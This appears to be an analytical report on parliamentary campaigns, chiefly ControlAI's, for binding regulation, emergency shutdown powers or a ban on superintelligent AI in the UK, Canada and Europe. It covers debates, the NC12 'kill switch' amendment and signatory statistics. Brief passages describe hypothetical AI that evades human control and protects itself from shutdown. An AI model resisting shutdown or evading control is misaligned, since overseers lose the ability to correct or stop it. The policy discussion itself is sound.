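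To support the international side of the case, Hunt cited a landmark treaty that the nuclear powers agreed in the 1980s, when the Cold War still threatened annihilation, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which over 98% of the world's countries have ratified. Clement-Jones added the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and claimed that every country signed it within two years. The treaty is still impressive, but agreement was slower than Clement-Jones claimed. It came into force in 1989 and did not have every country's ratification until 2009.

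Lord Markham gave the best answer to these precedents. Building a nuclear weapon takes enriched uranium and huge facilities that other countries can observe, and North Korea still built one. Markham thought superintelligence would need fewer resources and be easier to hide, and that whoever built it first might win everything. If so, a moratorium that only the West obeyed would let the worst actors win. This objection applies to a one-sided moratorium, and Hunt had asked for an international one. But an international agreement becomes one-sided if some countries cheat, so the supporters needed to explain how to catch them. Foster asked for "verifiable commitments" from every major AI-developing nation, but nobody said how inspectors would verify them.

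### What the doubters wanted, and what ministers said

Several of the doubters wanted tougher regulation than Britain has. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but saw no prospect of one while Donald Trump was president. She proposed instead making researchers tell the government what they are working on, and making companies report on their use of AI and submit to audits. Tarassenko wanted ministers to consult on giving the AI Security Institute a basis in law, with power to make companies open their models for testing. At present it relies on their consent. Lord Patel favoured national rules and cooperation with countries that had begun to regulate, such as South Korea and Australia. All of this would be binding regulation, so a peer could reject Hunt's moratorium and still fully agree with ControlAI's request to the government.

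Tarassenko also raised a problem of definition. Google DeepMind grades AI on a five-level scale, from matching an unskilled person to outperforming every human. On that scale AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, already counts as superhuman, though only at one narrow task. A law against superhuman AI would therefore have to exclude narrow systems, or it would cover one of the field's most useful tools.

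Lloyd's reply to the debate did not mention a moratorium. She described the existing approach, in which sector regulators oversee AI at the point of use. She said the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, was helping to distribute £15 million for research on keeping AI aligned with human values, and coordinated a network of ten countries working on AI evaluation. She also cited investment, including more than £500 million for British AI companies, and said that leading in the development and deployment of AI was "the way that will keep us safest of all". *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reported her reply as a dismissal of the call.

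Clement-Jones had attacked the point-of-use approach before Lloyd defended it. A regulator can supervise how a hospital uses a diagnostic tool, but if a system is cleverer than its regulator, supervising its use sector by sector will not control it. Lloyd did not answer this objection. The government's position makes sense if superintelligence is distant or impossible, and Lloyd had said on 26 January that its definition and feasibility were disputed. Yet on 3 February, when Baroness Berger asked when it might arrive, the government whip Lord Leong told the Lords that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030. He said this would have a significant impact on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

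Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, rejected calls, "including in Parliament", to pause AI and described a pause as a "double betrayal", according to The European's *Britain must shape AI future*. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not mention a dedicated AI bill, as DLA Piper (2026) noted.

### Amendment NC12

Legislators who wanted to change the law therefore had to find another bill. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill updates the security rules for organisations that run essential services and extends them to large data centres. On 18 March 2026 Sobel tabled a new clause to it, NC12. ControlAI worked on the proposal with him, and Computer Weekly and other publications called it a "kill switch". Fear of superintelligence partly prompted the proposal, but it had to take the form of a cyber-security measure to fit this bill.

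The clause would not have created the power immediately. It would have allowed ministers to make regulations that gave the secretary of state "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* sets out the emergency that would justify an order. The secretary of state must have reasonable grounds to believe all of the following:

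- There is a security or operational compromise to one or more relevant networks or information systems.
- An AI system used or deployed by a data centre caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the system acted autonomously.
- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

A risk counts as catastrophic if it is reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, defence or intelligence capabilities, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

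After giving an order, the secretary of state would have seven days to report the reasons to Parliament and would have to try to arrange a debate in each House. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line open to the minister and rehearse for emergencies. Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime. If officials closed premises or turned systems off, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or order compensation.

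A separate duty, the only part of the amendment to mention superintelligence, would have required ministers to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of such emergencies. The reports would have had to cover work on AI that fits Andrea Miotti's description of superintelligence, able to threaten national security unaided, evade human control and destabilise international relations, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents these words as a definition and suggests that it could be the first in any country's law. That reading is generous, because "including" makes superintelligent AI one example of a wider class, and the shutdown power does not depend on the phrase. The wording would, however, have put ControlAI's description of the danger into an Act of Parliament.

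Sobel claimed more for the clause than its text supports. On 2 June he told MPs that it would cover the development of superintelligent AI in UK data centres as well as AI-driven cyber-attacks, and that ministers could act on sufficient evidence that things would go wrong, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). But the clause defines "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to those who run essential services. A company still training a model privately would not normally meet that test. The minister also could not act until a network had been compromised, but would not have to wait for the wider catastrophe. The operators' duties to install equipment and hold exercises do extend to data centres used for training, which may be what Sobel had in mind.

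Eleven MPs had added their names by 3 June.

| Party | Sponsors, including Sobel |
|---|---|
| Labour (8) | Alex Sobel, Chris Bloore, Dawn Butler, Neil Duncan-Jordan, Brian Leishman, John McDonnell, Samantha Niblett, John Whitby |
| Conservative (2) | George Freeman, Desmond Swayne |
| Plaid Cymru (1) | Ben Lake |
| Independent (1) | Iqbal Mohamed |

Lake, Mohamed and Duncan-Jordan had spoken in the December debate, and Butler had chaired it. Two-thirds of the sponsors were Labour MPs asking a Labour government to accept a power it had not sought. Sobel, one of the sponsors, later wrote on PoliticsHome that he had joined the more than 125 parliamentarians supporting ControlAI's call for binding regulation.

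### Debated in the Commons, then revived in the Lords

The Commons considered the amendment on 16 June, at the bill's report stage, when the whole House can propose changes. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists NC12 among the new clauses grouped for debate. Sobel argued that the cost would be small, since only a few data centres would need new equipment and some already had it. A single cyber-attack on an NHS supplier in 2024 had disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and cost at least £32.7 million. He also cited the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 as a precedent for sweeping emergency powers.

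That precedent may work against him, because a sceptic could ask why ministers who already have emergency powers need more. The bill also lets the secretary of state give directions in the interests of national security. NC12's clearest addition was that operators would have had to install a means of shutting down and rehearse using it before anyone needed it.

Melanie Ward, a Labour MP who was not a sponsor, argued more forcefully than Sobel about superintelligence. Ward said that humans have always been the most intelligent beings on the planet and must be able to switch off systems that could act outside their control. Another Labour MP, Luke Myer, also supported last-resort powers. But Sobel had already told the House that he would not push the clause to a vote (Hansard, 2026), and asked the minister to consider adding it to the bill.

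MPs debated NC12 but never voted on it. They voted on three other proposed changes, and Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the government defeated all three, by margins of between 84 and 178 votes. NC12 would very probably have lost too, and a vote would have forced its Labour sponsors to choose between supporting the clause and obeying their whips. Sobel's decision meant they did not have to choose, but it also means that nobody knows how many MPs would have supported the power.

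The bill then went to the Lords, where members complained in a debate on 14 July that it had an "AI-shaped hole", according to Howse (2026), in *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*. Clement-Jones revived the shutdown idea there with his own amendment, which he called a "vital safety net" that could stop a runaway system before it damaged critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The bill had not become law by late August. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that peers were still tabling changes on 21 August, including one from Baroness Kidron, a signatory, to bring smaller data centres under the rules if an incident at one could seriously affect the country.

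### Why a shutdown power is not a limit on building

Under NC12, a company could have built a superintelligent system in Britain without breaking any law, provided its data centre met the requirements on equipment and drills. The minister could have intervened only in an emergency. A ban or moratorium applies earlier, when a developer decides what to train, even if nothing has gone wrong. A shutdown power is still binding, because operators who ignored their duties would commit an offence, but it regulates the response to a disaster.

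Politicians can consistently support emergency shutdown powers and oppose a ban. In January, Markham argued against a unilateral moratorium, and in the same speech called for heavy investment in kill switches, which Britain could then offer to the world. In June, Ward assured MPs that NC12 was not meant to hinder the development of beneficial AI. Sponsorship of the amendment is therefore evidence of support for emergency powers, but it gives little indication of how the sponsors would vote on a ban.

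The two policies also rest on different assumptions about the danger. A kill switch helps only if people notice the emergency in time and the system is still running where they can turn it off. Those conditions are plausible for a cyber-attack run from a British data centre, but the switch would not stop an attack run from servers in another country. The conditions are much less plausible for the kind of system Strasburger described in January, which learns that protecting itself from shutdown helps it reach its goals. Anyone who shares that fear has reason to want a limit on building such systems as well, and Sobel introduced a bill in September to impose one.

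## Who had signed in the UK by summer 2026

By 5 May 2026, 93 members of the UK Parliament and 32 members of the devolved legislatures had signed ControlAI's statement. lgonza writes in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* that the Westminster group was "almost equally split" between the Commons and the Lords. The list of supporters ControlAI published that month names 120 different people, with the Labour MP Kim Johnson listed twice. They are 44 MPs, 44 peers and all 32 devolved members, so the five missing signatories must be MPs or peers.

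ControlAI does not give party labels. The table matches each name to a party or group and, for Westminster, compares the result with the June 2026 membership figures in the UK Parliament's *State of the parties* and *Lords membership*.

| Party or group | MPs | Peers | Devolved members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 of 402 | 8 of 215 | 6 | 39 |
| Conservative | 3 of 116 | 16 of 242 | 2 | 21 |
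| Scottish National Party (SNP) | 5 of 7 | – | 9 | 14 |
| Crossbench | – | 10 of 154 | – | 10 |
| Green parties | 4 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Liberal Democrat | 1 of 72 | 3 of 74 | 1 | 5 |
| Alliance (Northern Ireland) | 1 of 1 | – | 3 | 4 |
| Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP) | 1 of 2 | – | 3 | 4 |
| Non-affiliated peers | – | 4 of 45 | – | 4 |
| Bishops | – | 2 of 22 | – | 2 |
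| People Before Profit | – | – | 1 | 1 |

Lord Cashman, who has moved in and out of the Labour group, appears here as non-affiliated. The Lords shares are slightly too high because four of the listed peers lost their seats on 29 April along with other hereditary members, as the House of Lords Library explains.

### Where support is thin

The campaign did best among small parties of the centre and left. The SNP, Plaid Cymru and the Greens together hold 16 of the 650 Commons seats but account for 13 of the 44 named MPs. Their members risk little by reminding a Labour government of its party's promise. Labour MPs would be criticising their own side, and only about 6% of them signed. That share rises to about 8% if ministers, who can hardly sign, are excluded. The law allows at most 95 ministers in the Commons.

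Some of the Labour signatories had already defied their party. Rachael Maskell, Neil Duncan-Jordan and Brian Leishman were three of the four MPs whom Labour suspended in July 2025, and John McDonnell was one of the seven it suspended a year earlier. Other Labour signatories were less rebellious, including several who entered Parliament in 2024, such as Sarah Russell and Alison Hume.

Only one of the Liberal Democrats' 72 MPs, Wera Hobhouse, is on the list, which is surprising because Lord Clement-Jones, the party's technology spokesperson in the Lords, is one of the most active supporters of ControlAI's campaign. The Conservatives have three MPs on the list, less than 3% of their total. Reform UK has nobody on it in any chamber, and neither do the Democratic Unionist Party and Sinn Féin, the two largest parties in Northern Ireland. None of the 13 independent MPs is on it either. Iqbal Mohamed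 is absent even though he opened the December debate on AI safety, so a missing name does not necessarily mean indifference.

### What share of parliamentarians signed

lgonza and a co-author put the campaign's reach at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That seems too high. The UK's five legislatures had roughly 1,700 members when they made their count.

| Chamber | Signatories, 5 May 2026 | Members | Share |
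|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | about 47 | 650 | 7% |
| House of Lords | about 46 | 767 | 6% |
| Scottish Parliament | 16 | 129 | 12% |
| Welsh Senedd | 9 | 60 | 15% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 7 | 90 | 8% |
| All five | 125 | 1,696 | 7.4% |

lgonza and the co-author most likely counted signatories from the devolved legislatures but left those legislatures' other members out of the total. Dividing 125 by 1,417, the combined membership of the Commons and Lords, gives 8.8%, almost exactly their figure. Counting only the 93 Westminster signatories gives 6.6%.

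The size of the Lords is uncertain. UK Parliament's figure of 767 covers only members eligible to take part, and dates from after most hereditary peers had left. Parallel Parliament's *View information on the Lords currently active in the House of Lords* gave 848 around the start of May, which would lower the overall share to 7.0%. The Senedd grew to 96 seats at an election two days after the count, but this barely changes the share.

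The correction matters because lgonza and the co-author compare their 8.9% with the share of British councillors who signed a Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge, about 6.8%. With the corrected denominator, the two campaigns reached nearly the same share. Devolved members, who have no vote at Westminster, make up a quarter of ControlAI's total.

The claim about speed has a similar problem. lgonza and the co-author rank ControlAI among the fastest of nine campaigns, at about 94 signatories a year. Zero Hour, which asks parliamentarians to back its Climate and Nature Bill, gained about 45 a year, reaching 192 MPs and 54 peers in about five and a half years. But ControlAI and Zero Hour each recruited about 35 MPs a year. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 MPs in about 12 months from March 2011.

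ControlAI had a harder start than most of these groups. Zero Hour, for example, began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. So ControlAI's speed is still impressive for such an unfamiliar cause, but its support is far below the level that preceded the Climate Change Act 2008. Friends of the Earth's campaign for that law got 412 MPs, 64% of the Commons, to sign an early day motion, a similarly easy step.

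### How senior the signatories are

Many of the most prominent signatories formerly held high office. Lord Browne of Ladyton was a Labour defence secretary. Among the Conservatives, Sir John Whittingdale was culture secretary, Baroness Evans of Bowes Park led the House of Lords for six years, and Lord Howell of Guildford served in Margaret Thatcher's cabinet. Lord Butler of Brockwell, a crossbencher, was the country's most senior civil servant under three prime ministers. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee led the Democratic Unionists and was first minister of Northern Ireland.

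Leaving office frees ministers to sign, so it is hard to tell whether those who signed afterwards had changed their minds. One signatory, Viscount Camrose, was AI minister in the Conservative government that relied on voluntary measures. Two others, Anneliese Dodds and Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, served under Keir Starmer while Labour failed to produce its promised bill, and both left the government in the first half of 2025.

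The list appears to include no serving UK minister or government whip, but not all the signatories are backbenchers. Camrose and Earl Howe sat on the Conservative front bench in the Lords. Kirsty Blackman became the SNP's chief whip at Westminster after the 2024 election. Claire Hanna leads the SDLP, and Naomi Long leads Alliance and was also Northern Ireland's justice minister. None of these posts gives its holder a say in whether the UK government publishes an AI bill.

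A few signatories have influence over what Parliament discusses. Bob Blackman, a Conservative MP, chairs the Backbench Business Committee, which allots debating time and by May had approved another debate on the risks of advanced AI. He also chairs the 1922 Committee, which represents Conservative backbenchers. Lord Alton of Liverpool became chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights after the 2024 election. Chi Onwurah, whom MPs elected that year to chair the Commons science and technology committee, is not on the list.

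Overall, peers were no more likely than MPs to sign, even though they face no voters and looser party discipline. The pattern varied by party. Conservative peers were more than twice as likely as Conservative MPs to have signed, while Labour MPs were more likely to have signed than Labour peers. Emails from constituents may have helped persuade Labour MPs, and some peers rarely attend the Lords, which would make them hard for campaigners to reach.

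ControlAI usually describes its supporters as "cross-party", and they do include people who disagree about most things, such as John McDonnell and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne. The description does not mean that any large party has adopted the statement as policy. If slightly under half of those briefed in person by February 2026 signed, about 65 did not. Their names and reasons are not public. Some may have held posts that prevented them from signing, and others may have found the argument unconvincing.

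### What a signature means

ControlAI's staff take the signatures as evidence of real concern. In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, Leticia García Martínez calls a public stance "a tangible, verifiable signal" that lawmakers understand the issue and care about it. The best argument for this view is that staffers and MPs had expected the word "extinction" to put everyone off, so they evidently thought signing was politically risky.

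No prominent critic appears to have attacked the list in public, but there are reasons to be cautious about it. Signing demands little, and someone who wants only modest rules can accept every request in the statement. Someone could also sign without taking in the boldest part. A sympathetic reader who commented on García Martínez's article found the statement wordy and thought the contrast between specialised and superintelligent AI was unclear on a cursory read, which may well be all that busy MPs give it.

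lgonza and the co-author rate the commitment as "high", the same rating they give Zero Hour's. This is generous. They give publicly backing specific legislation as an example of a high commitment, and Zero Hour asks for support for a particular bill. ControlAI's signatories name no bill and no deadline. A fairer rating would be moderate: the subject is unusual enough to invite ridicule, but the policy was in the governing party's manifesto.

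Signatories who have explained their support want different things. Lord Browne, in an endorsement on ControlAI's website, warns that the risks of superintelligence could be existential and writes that "Control must come first". Lord Goldsmith complains that governments are far behind the companies even as senior people in AI raise the alarm, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Both give reasons for urgency, but neither specifies in these remarks whether the law should require testing, require licences or impose a ban.

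Camrose wants explicit regulation of systems that pose existential risks, including off-switches, ways to retrain them and independent oversight, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*. These rules would be demanding, but companies could still build such systems. Baroness Berger told Ahmed that success would mean formally recognising superintelligent AI as a security threat, with guardrails, and investing seriously in Britain's own AI. She worries that companies are racing towards something dangerous and that Britain is being left behind. In Parliament, Dodds has asked for compulsory evaluations, Hunt for an international moratorium and Ben Lake for a worldwide ban.

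There is some evidence that signatories are more willing than their colleagues to go beyond the statement. Of the five peers who spoke for a moratorium or prohibition on 29 January, four (Hunt, Foster, Clement-Jones and the Bishop of Hereford) had signed by May. None of the five who doubted or opposed a moratorium had signed. Nine of the 12 MPs who sponsored the shutdown amendment had also signed. But ControlAI had helped several of these people with their speeches or with the amendment, and members who speak about superintelligence are likely to be the campaign's keenest supporters. Their views are a poor guide to those of the hundred or so signatories who had made no public statement about extinction risk.

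In August 2026, ControlAI's home page still blurred the difference between regulation and a ban. ControlAI promoted "prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI" at the top of the page and said further down that over 125 UK lawmakers supported its campaign. Signatories who wanted a ban had a chance to say so in September, when more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back one (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

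## Canadian legislators and the call for a treaty, 2025 to 2026

On 3 June 2026, ControlAI launched a Canadian campaign with the support of more than 30 MPs and senators. They asked their government to negotiate an international ban on superintelligence, whereas the British signatories had asked for binding regulation.

### What the Canadian statement demands

Canadian signatories of the statement published by ControlAI have publicly called on Canada to seek an international agreement, on the principle of "trust but verify", that would "prohibit the development of superintelligent AI". This is a stricter position than that of UK signatories, who could be satisfied with testing rules. The Canadian statement sets no conditions for lifting the ban, unlike the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025.

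"Trust but verify" is a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan made famous during nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union. It implies that countries would check one another's compliance, probably through inspections. The statement does not specify what inspectors would look for, which countries would have to join or what would happen to a country that cheated. The peers who argued for a moratorium in January left out much the same details.

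ControlAI defines superintelligent AI here by its danger, using the same wording as Alex Sobel's shutdown amendment. This definition makes the ban easier to support, since few politicians would defend building such a system, but it requires negotiators to judge the danger of systems that do not exist yet.

The statement also exaggerates slightly when it says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have warned of "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The 2023 statement they signed called for making the risk a priority alongside nuclear war, but did not compare the size of the two dangers. The UK text reports their warning more accurately.

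In one respect, the Canadian signatories ask for less than the British ones, who want a domestic law. They do not ask Parliament to ban anything during treaty negotiations, which can take years, so a signatory could oppose a ban that applied only in Canada without contradicting the statement. They do call protection from superintelligence "at home and abroad" a national security priority. ControlAI itself wants more, and encourages the Canadian public to ask MPs for legislation prohibiting the development of superintelligence.

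David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, endorsed the campaign, arguing that no developer could meet an effective set of rules today because the companies do not properly understand their own systems. If he is right, a strict enough British law would stop the same work as the treaty.

### Who signed

At the launch, 12 legislators signed individually, and Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a party that wants independence for Quebec. The Bloc won 22 seats in the April 2025 election, but one of those MPs, Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, signed separately as an independent. Champoux's signature therefore presumably covers 21 MPs, for a total of 33. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists three more senators: Paulette Senior, Judy A. White and Jim Quinn.

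| Party or group | MPs | Senators |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc Québécois | 21, through one signature | – |
| Conservative | 4 | 1 |
| Liberal | 3 | – |
| Independent MP | 1 | – |
| Independent Senators Group | – | 2 |
| Canadian Senators Group | – | 1 |
| Senators not on the launch list | – | 3 |
| **Total** | **29 of 343 (8.5%)** | **7 of 105 (6.7%)** |

These shares are slightly higher than those ControlAI reached in the British House of Commons and House of Lords after about a year and a half, and the Canadian demand is much stronger. But the Bloc accounts for most of the total. Without its collective signature, the campaign had eight MPs, or 2.3% of the Canadian House of Commons. Those eight include about 2% of the governing Liberals and 3% of the Conservatives, but no New Democrats or Greens.

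Champoux's signature is hard to compare with the others. It publicly commits the Bloc, so its MPs would probably vote together if the question came up, but it is poor evidence of what each of them thinks, since some may have given the subject little attention. The Bloc also has no prospect of forming a government that would have to negotiate the treaty.

Support is concentrated in Quebec, which elected 24 of the 29 MPs. Most of the 24 belong to the Bloc Québécois, but they also include Steven Guilbeault, a Liberal, and Joël Godin, a Conservative. Yoshua Bengio and the AI research institute Mila are based in Montreal, which may have made Quebec politicians more familiar with the issue.

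Canada's senators are appointed, can serve until they are 75 and, like British peers, do not face election. They were more than twice as likely to sign as MPs outside the Bloc Québécois, whereas British peers and MPs signed at about the same rate. Only seven senators signed, so the difference in Canada may be due to chance.

All three Liberal signatories (Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Guilbeault) are former cabinet ministers. Guilbeault had resigned from the cabinet about six months earlier over a pipeline agreement. As in Britain, the governing party's best-known supporters no longer had to defend the government's position.

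### More than 120 briefings

Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher who had worked with Bengio at Mila, led the Canadian work, using the approach ControlAI had developed in Britain. ControlAI says that more than 120 MPs and senators, over a quarter of the Canadian Parliament, were briefed in just over nine months, including 34 whom Buteau briefed in February 2026.

Andrea Miotti wrote in *ControlAI 2025 impact report* (March 2026) that ControlAI had one employee in Canada and one in Germany, and that together they had gone from about 50 briefings to more than 100 in two months.

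ControlAI has not published a conversion rate for Canada, but its briefings there seem to have produced signatures at a lower rate than in the UK. If every individual signatory had been briefed, about one in eight of the 120 briefed signed in their own name, compared with nearly one in two in the UK. Counting all the Bloc MPs raises the Canadian figure to about three in ten, though Buteau may not have met all of them. A lower rate isn't surprising, since the Canadian statement asks for more and the campaign was newer.

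### What the committees heard

ControlAI's staff and associates also testified before the Canadian House of Commons committees on ethics and on industry, and the Senate committees on human rights and on transport and communications. Miotti says ControlAI's work led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses included Miotti, Buteau, Krueger, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute.

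That claim is plausible for the choice of witnesses, but less so for the studies themselves. The ethics committee adopted the motion for its AI study on 17 September 2025, when Buteau's campaign was at most a few months old. Superintelligence was also only one of many subjects in the two studies. The ethics committee's study covered the challenges of AI and its regulation in general, while the Senate human rights committee's study covered AI's effects on human rights and economic security, especially for vulnerable groups.

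Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour had the first hour of the ethics committee's meeting on 1 December 2025 to themselves. They run Conjecture, the AI safety start-up where Miotti used to work. Leahy also advises ControlAI, and Alfour helped found it. According to the Canadian House of Commons' *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2025), Leahy made three recommendations:

- The government should publicly recognise superintelligence as a national and global security threat that poses a risk of extinction.
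- Canada should begin negotiating an international agreement to prohibit its development, and to restrict and monitor precursors such as AI that improves itself.
- Canada should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence on its soil.

The campaign statement six months later called for the international ban but not explicitly for the domestic one. It also omitted precursors, which Alfour had called a moving target. Some precursors, such as data centres and hacking skills, have legitimate economic or military uses. Alfour thought countries should regulate these by agreement, so that no country gives up these benefits alone. AI systems that do AI research without human oversight have fewer other uses, so countries would give up less by restricting them.

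An MP named Hardy asked whether other countries would take the lead if Canada stopped. Alfour answered that stopping would not hurt Canada, because no country could control a superintelligent system and any country that built one would endanger its own security. The chair then cut the answer short for lack of time. Alfour's argument is a good reason for Canada not to build such a system, but it would not restrain a government that believed it could keep control, so the campaign needs verification as well as persuasion.

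Another MP, Lapointe, asked about the importance of public bodies such as the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced systems. Alfour thought such testing was useful but said governments already had enough worrying results and should act on them. Lapointe found the evidence "very disturbing" and hoped countries could agree on rules.

Other advocates of international action did not ask for a ban. According to Canadian House of Commons records, one witness told the ethics committee that Canada should lay the groundwork for a treaty that the United States and China might sign "when the crisis hits". One speaker in the Senate of Canada argued, according to Senate records, that voluntary commitments were not enough and called for international mechanisms to ensure transparency and accountability.

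On 15 April 2026 Leahy testified again, this time as ControlAI's US director, before the transport and communications committee of the Senate of Canada (2026). The other witness was Emily Laidlaw, a specialist in cybersecurity law.

### The government's answer

The campaign began days before the government released its national AI strategy, as AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* notes. The strategy gave the AI Safety Institute C$50 million. Canadian campaigners had no equivalent of Labour's manifesto promise to cite, and the country's last attempt at a general AI law had failed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament.

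On 10 June, a week after the launch, the government introduced Bill C-34, which would impose a duty to act responsibly on AI chatbot companies. This regulation would be binding, but it would cover chatbots rather than superintelligence. Two AI safety advocates called the bill a good first step (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). One of them, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, warned that its effectiveness would depend heavily on the details. The other, the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown, wanted more done about chatbots that flatter their users.

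In September, after a researcher who had left Anthropic said that people in the industry feared AI could "kill us all", AI minister Evan Solomon said that the government was following the matter and that solutions existed (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears*, 2026). A week later, at a conference in Montreal, Solomon was asked whether AI posed an existential risk. He replied, "We take all the risks seriously," and announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to C$300 million in LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which aims to design AI that is safe from the start (The Canadian Press, *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*, 2026).

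Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, spoke on the same panel. He objected to people who put a figure such as 10% on the chance of extinction, because he said such figures are gut feelings rather than calculations. He also warned against letting a few Silicon Valley companies set the rules for everyone else. His objection is fair, but it does not apply to the Canadian statement, which gives no probability. The warning would matter more to anyone drafting a treaty, since the largest companies would have the most expertise to offer negotiators and the most to gain from favourable terms.

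By November Solomon was more direct about the risk. Jäger (2026) reported in *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'* that Solomon, speaking in Vancouver, called the possibility that an advanced system "goes rogue" a real concern. But he proposed nearly the opposite of a ban, saying, "To solve the alignment problem, you've got to build better AI." He also cited existing rules, such as the approval that AI medical devices need before sale, much as British ministers cite regulation at the point of use.

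Abroad, Solomon and the prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a Technology Stability Board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired and which coordinates financial regulation among major economies. Countries would cooperate through the new board on testing, incident reporting and the release of models. The Financial Stability Board cannot bind its members, so a board with the same powers could not enforce a prohibition.

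### The joint statement at the United Nations

In September Carney also joined leaders and ministers from 19 other countries, and the president of the European Commission, in a statement published on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also urged UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

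Crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting, but the leaders did not commit to stopping development at that point, and they did not call for a ban. Still, an institution that could verify what developers were doing would help anyone who later wanted a prohibition, so Canada's signatories could reasonably count it as progress.

The UK, the United States and China were not among the original signatories. Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Most of the leading developers are American, so a ban without the United States would not cover much of the work. Solomon said that Canada was advocating regulation "alongside our partners". When asked whether Canada was leading those efforts, he pointed to proposed chatbot rules (Coleman, *The Godfathers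 of AI Are Sounding the Alarm*, 2026).

### From signatures to a vote

ControlAI's account of its Canadian work lists briefings, testimony and written submissions to committees, but no motion, bill or amendment calling for the treaty. In Canada the government negotiates treaties, and Parliament cannot force it to open talks. A motion would suit this demand better than a bill, although ministers could ignore it. The Bloc is well placed to propose one because opposition parties choose the motion for debate on certain days, and the Commons then votes on it. Such a vote would show far more about Liberal and Conservative opinion than the seven signatures from those parties.

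Outside Canada and Europe, signatories of the September statement include two sitting members of parliament, Anthony Albanese of Australia and Lawrence Wong of Singapore. They signed as prime ministers and endorsed testing and common standards, whereas the Canadian legislators called for a ban. Miotti's March report described ControlAI's work in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, and announced plans to expand to the rest of the G7, where Japan is the only member country outside Europe and North America.

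## The European Parliament and national parliaments in Europe, 2023 to 2026

The EU has had binding rules for the most capable AI models since August 2025, which puts its legislators in a different position from those in London and Ottawa. The British campaign is still asking for such rules. Most European legislators who have proposed specific further measures have asked for an international agreement, leaving others to set its limits later. Very few are known to have called for a ban on superintelligence.

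Unlike members of a national parliament, the European Parliament's 720 members (MEPs) sit in cross-border political groups and cannot introduce bills. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all laws. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then amend and pass them. An MEP who wants a new law can write letters, put questions to the Commission or help to pass a resolution asking for one, but the Commission can refuse to propose it. MEPs have far more power once a proposal exists. The rapporteur, who negotiates a bill for the Parliament, and the shadow rapporteurs, who follow it for the other groups, can rewrite large parts of it.

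### The AI Act negotiators' letter, April 2023

Twelve MEPs who were negotiating the EU's AI Act published an open letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (Tudorache, Benifei, Voss and colleagues, 2023). Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit* dates it to 17 April 2023, less than a month after the Future of Life Institute had asked laboratories to pause for six months. The MEPs wrote that they shared some of the institute's concerns but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements", and they did not repeat its request for a pause.

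They promised to write rules into the AI Act specifically for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. They also asked European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and then US President Joe Biden to convene a global summit to agree on principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI. They came closest to asking for a slowdown when they invited other countries, "including non-democratic ones", to exercise restraint.

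The signatories came from five of the Parliament's seven groups at the time. Three belonged to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), three to the Greens, and two each to the Socialists and Democrats, the liberal Renew Europe and the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists. The letter was for people with a formal role in the bill, so it doesn't show what other MEPs thought.

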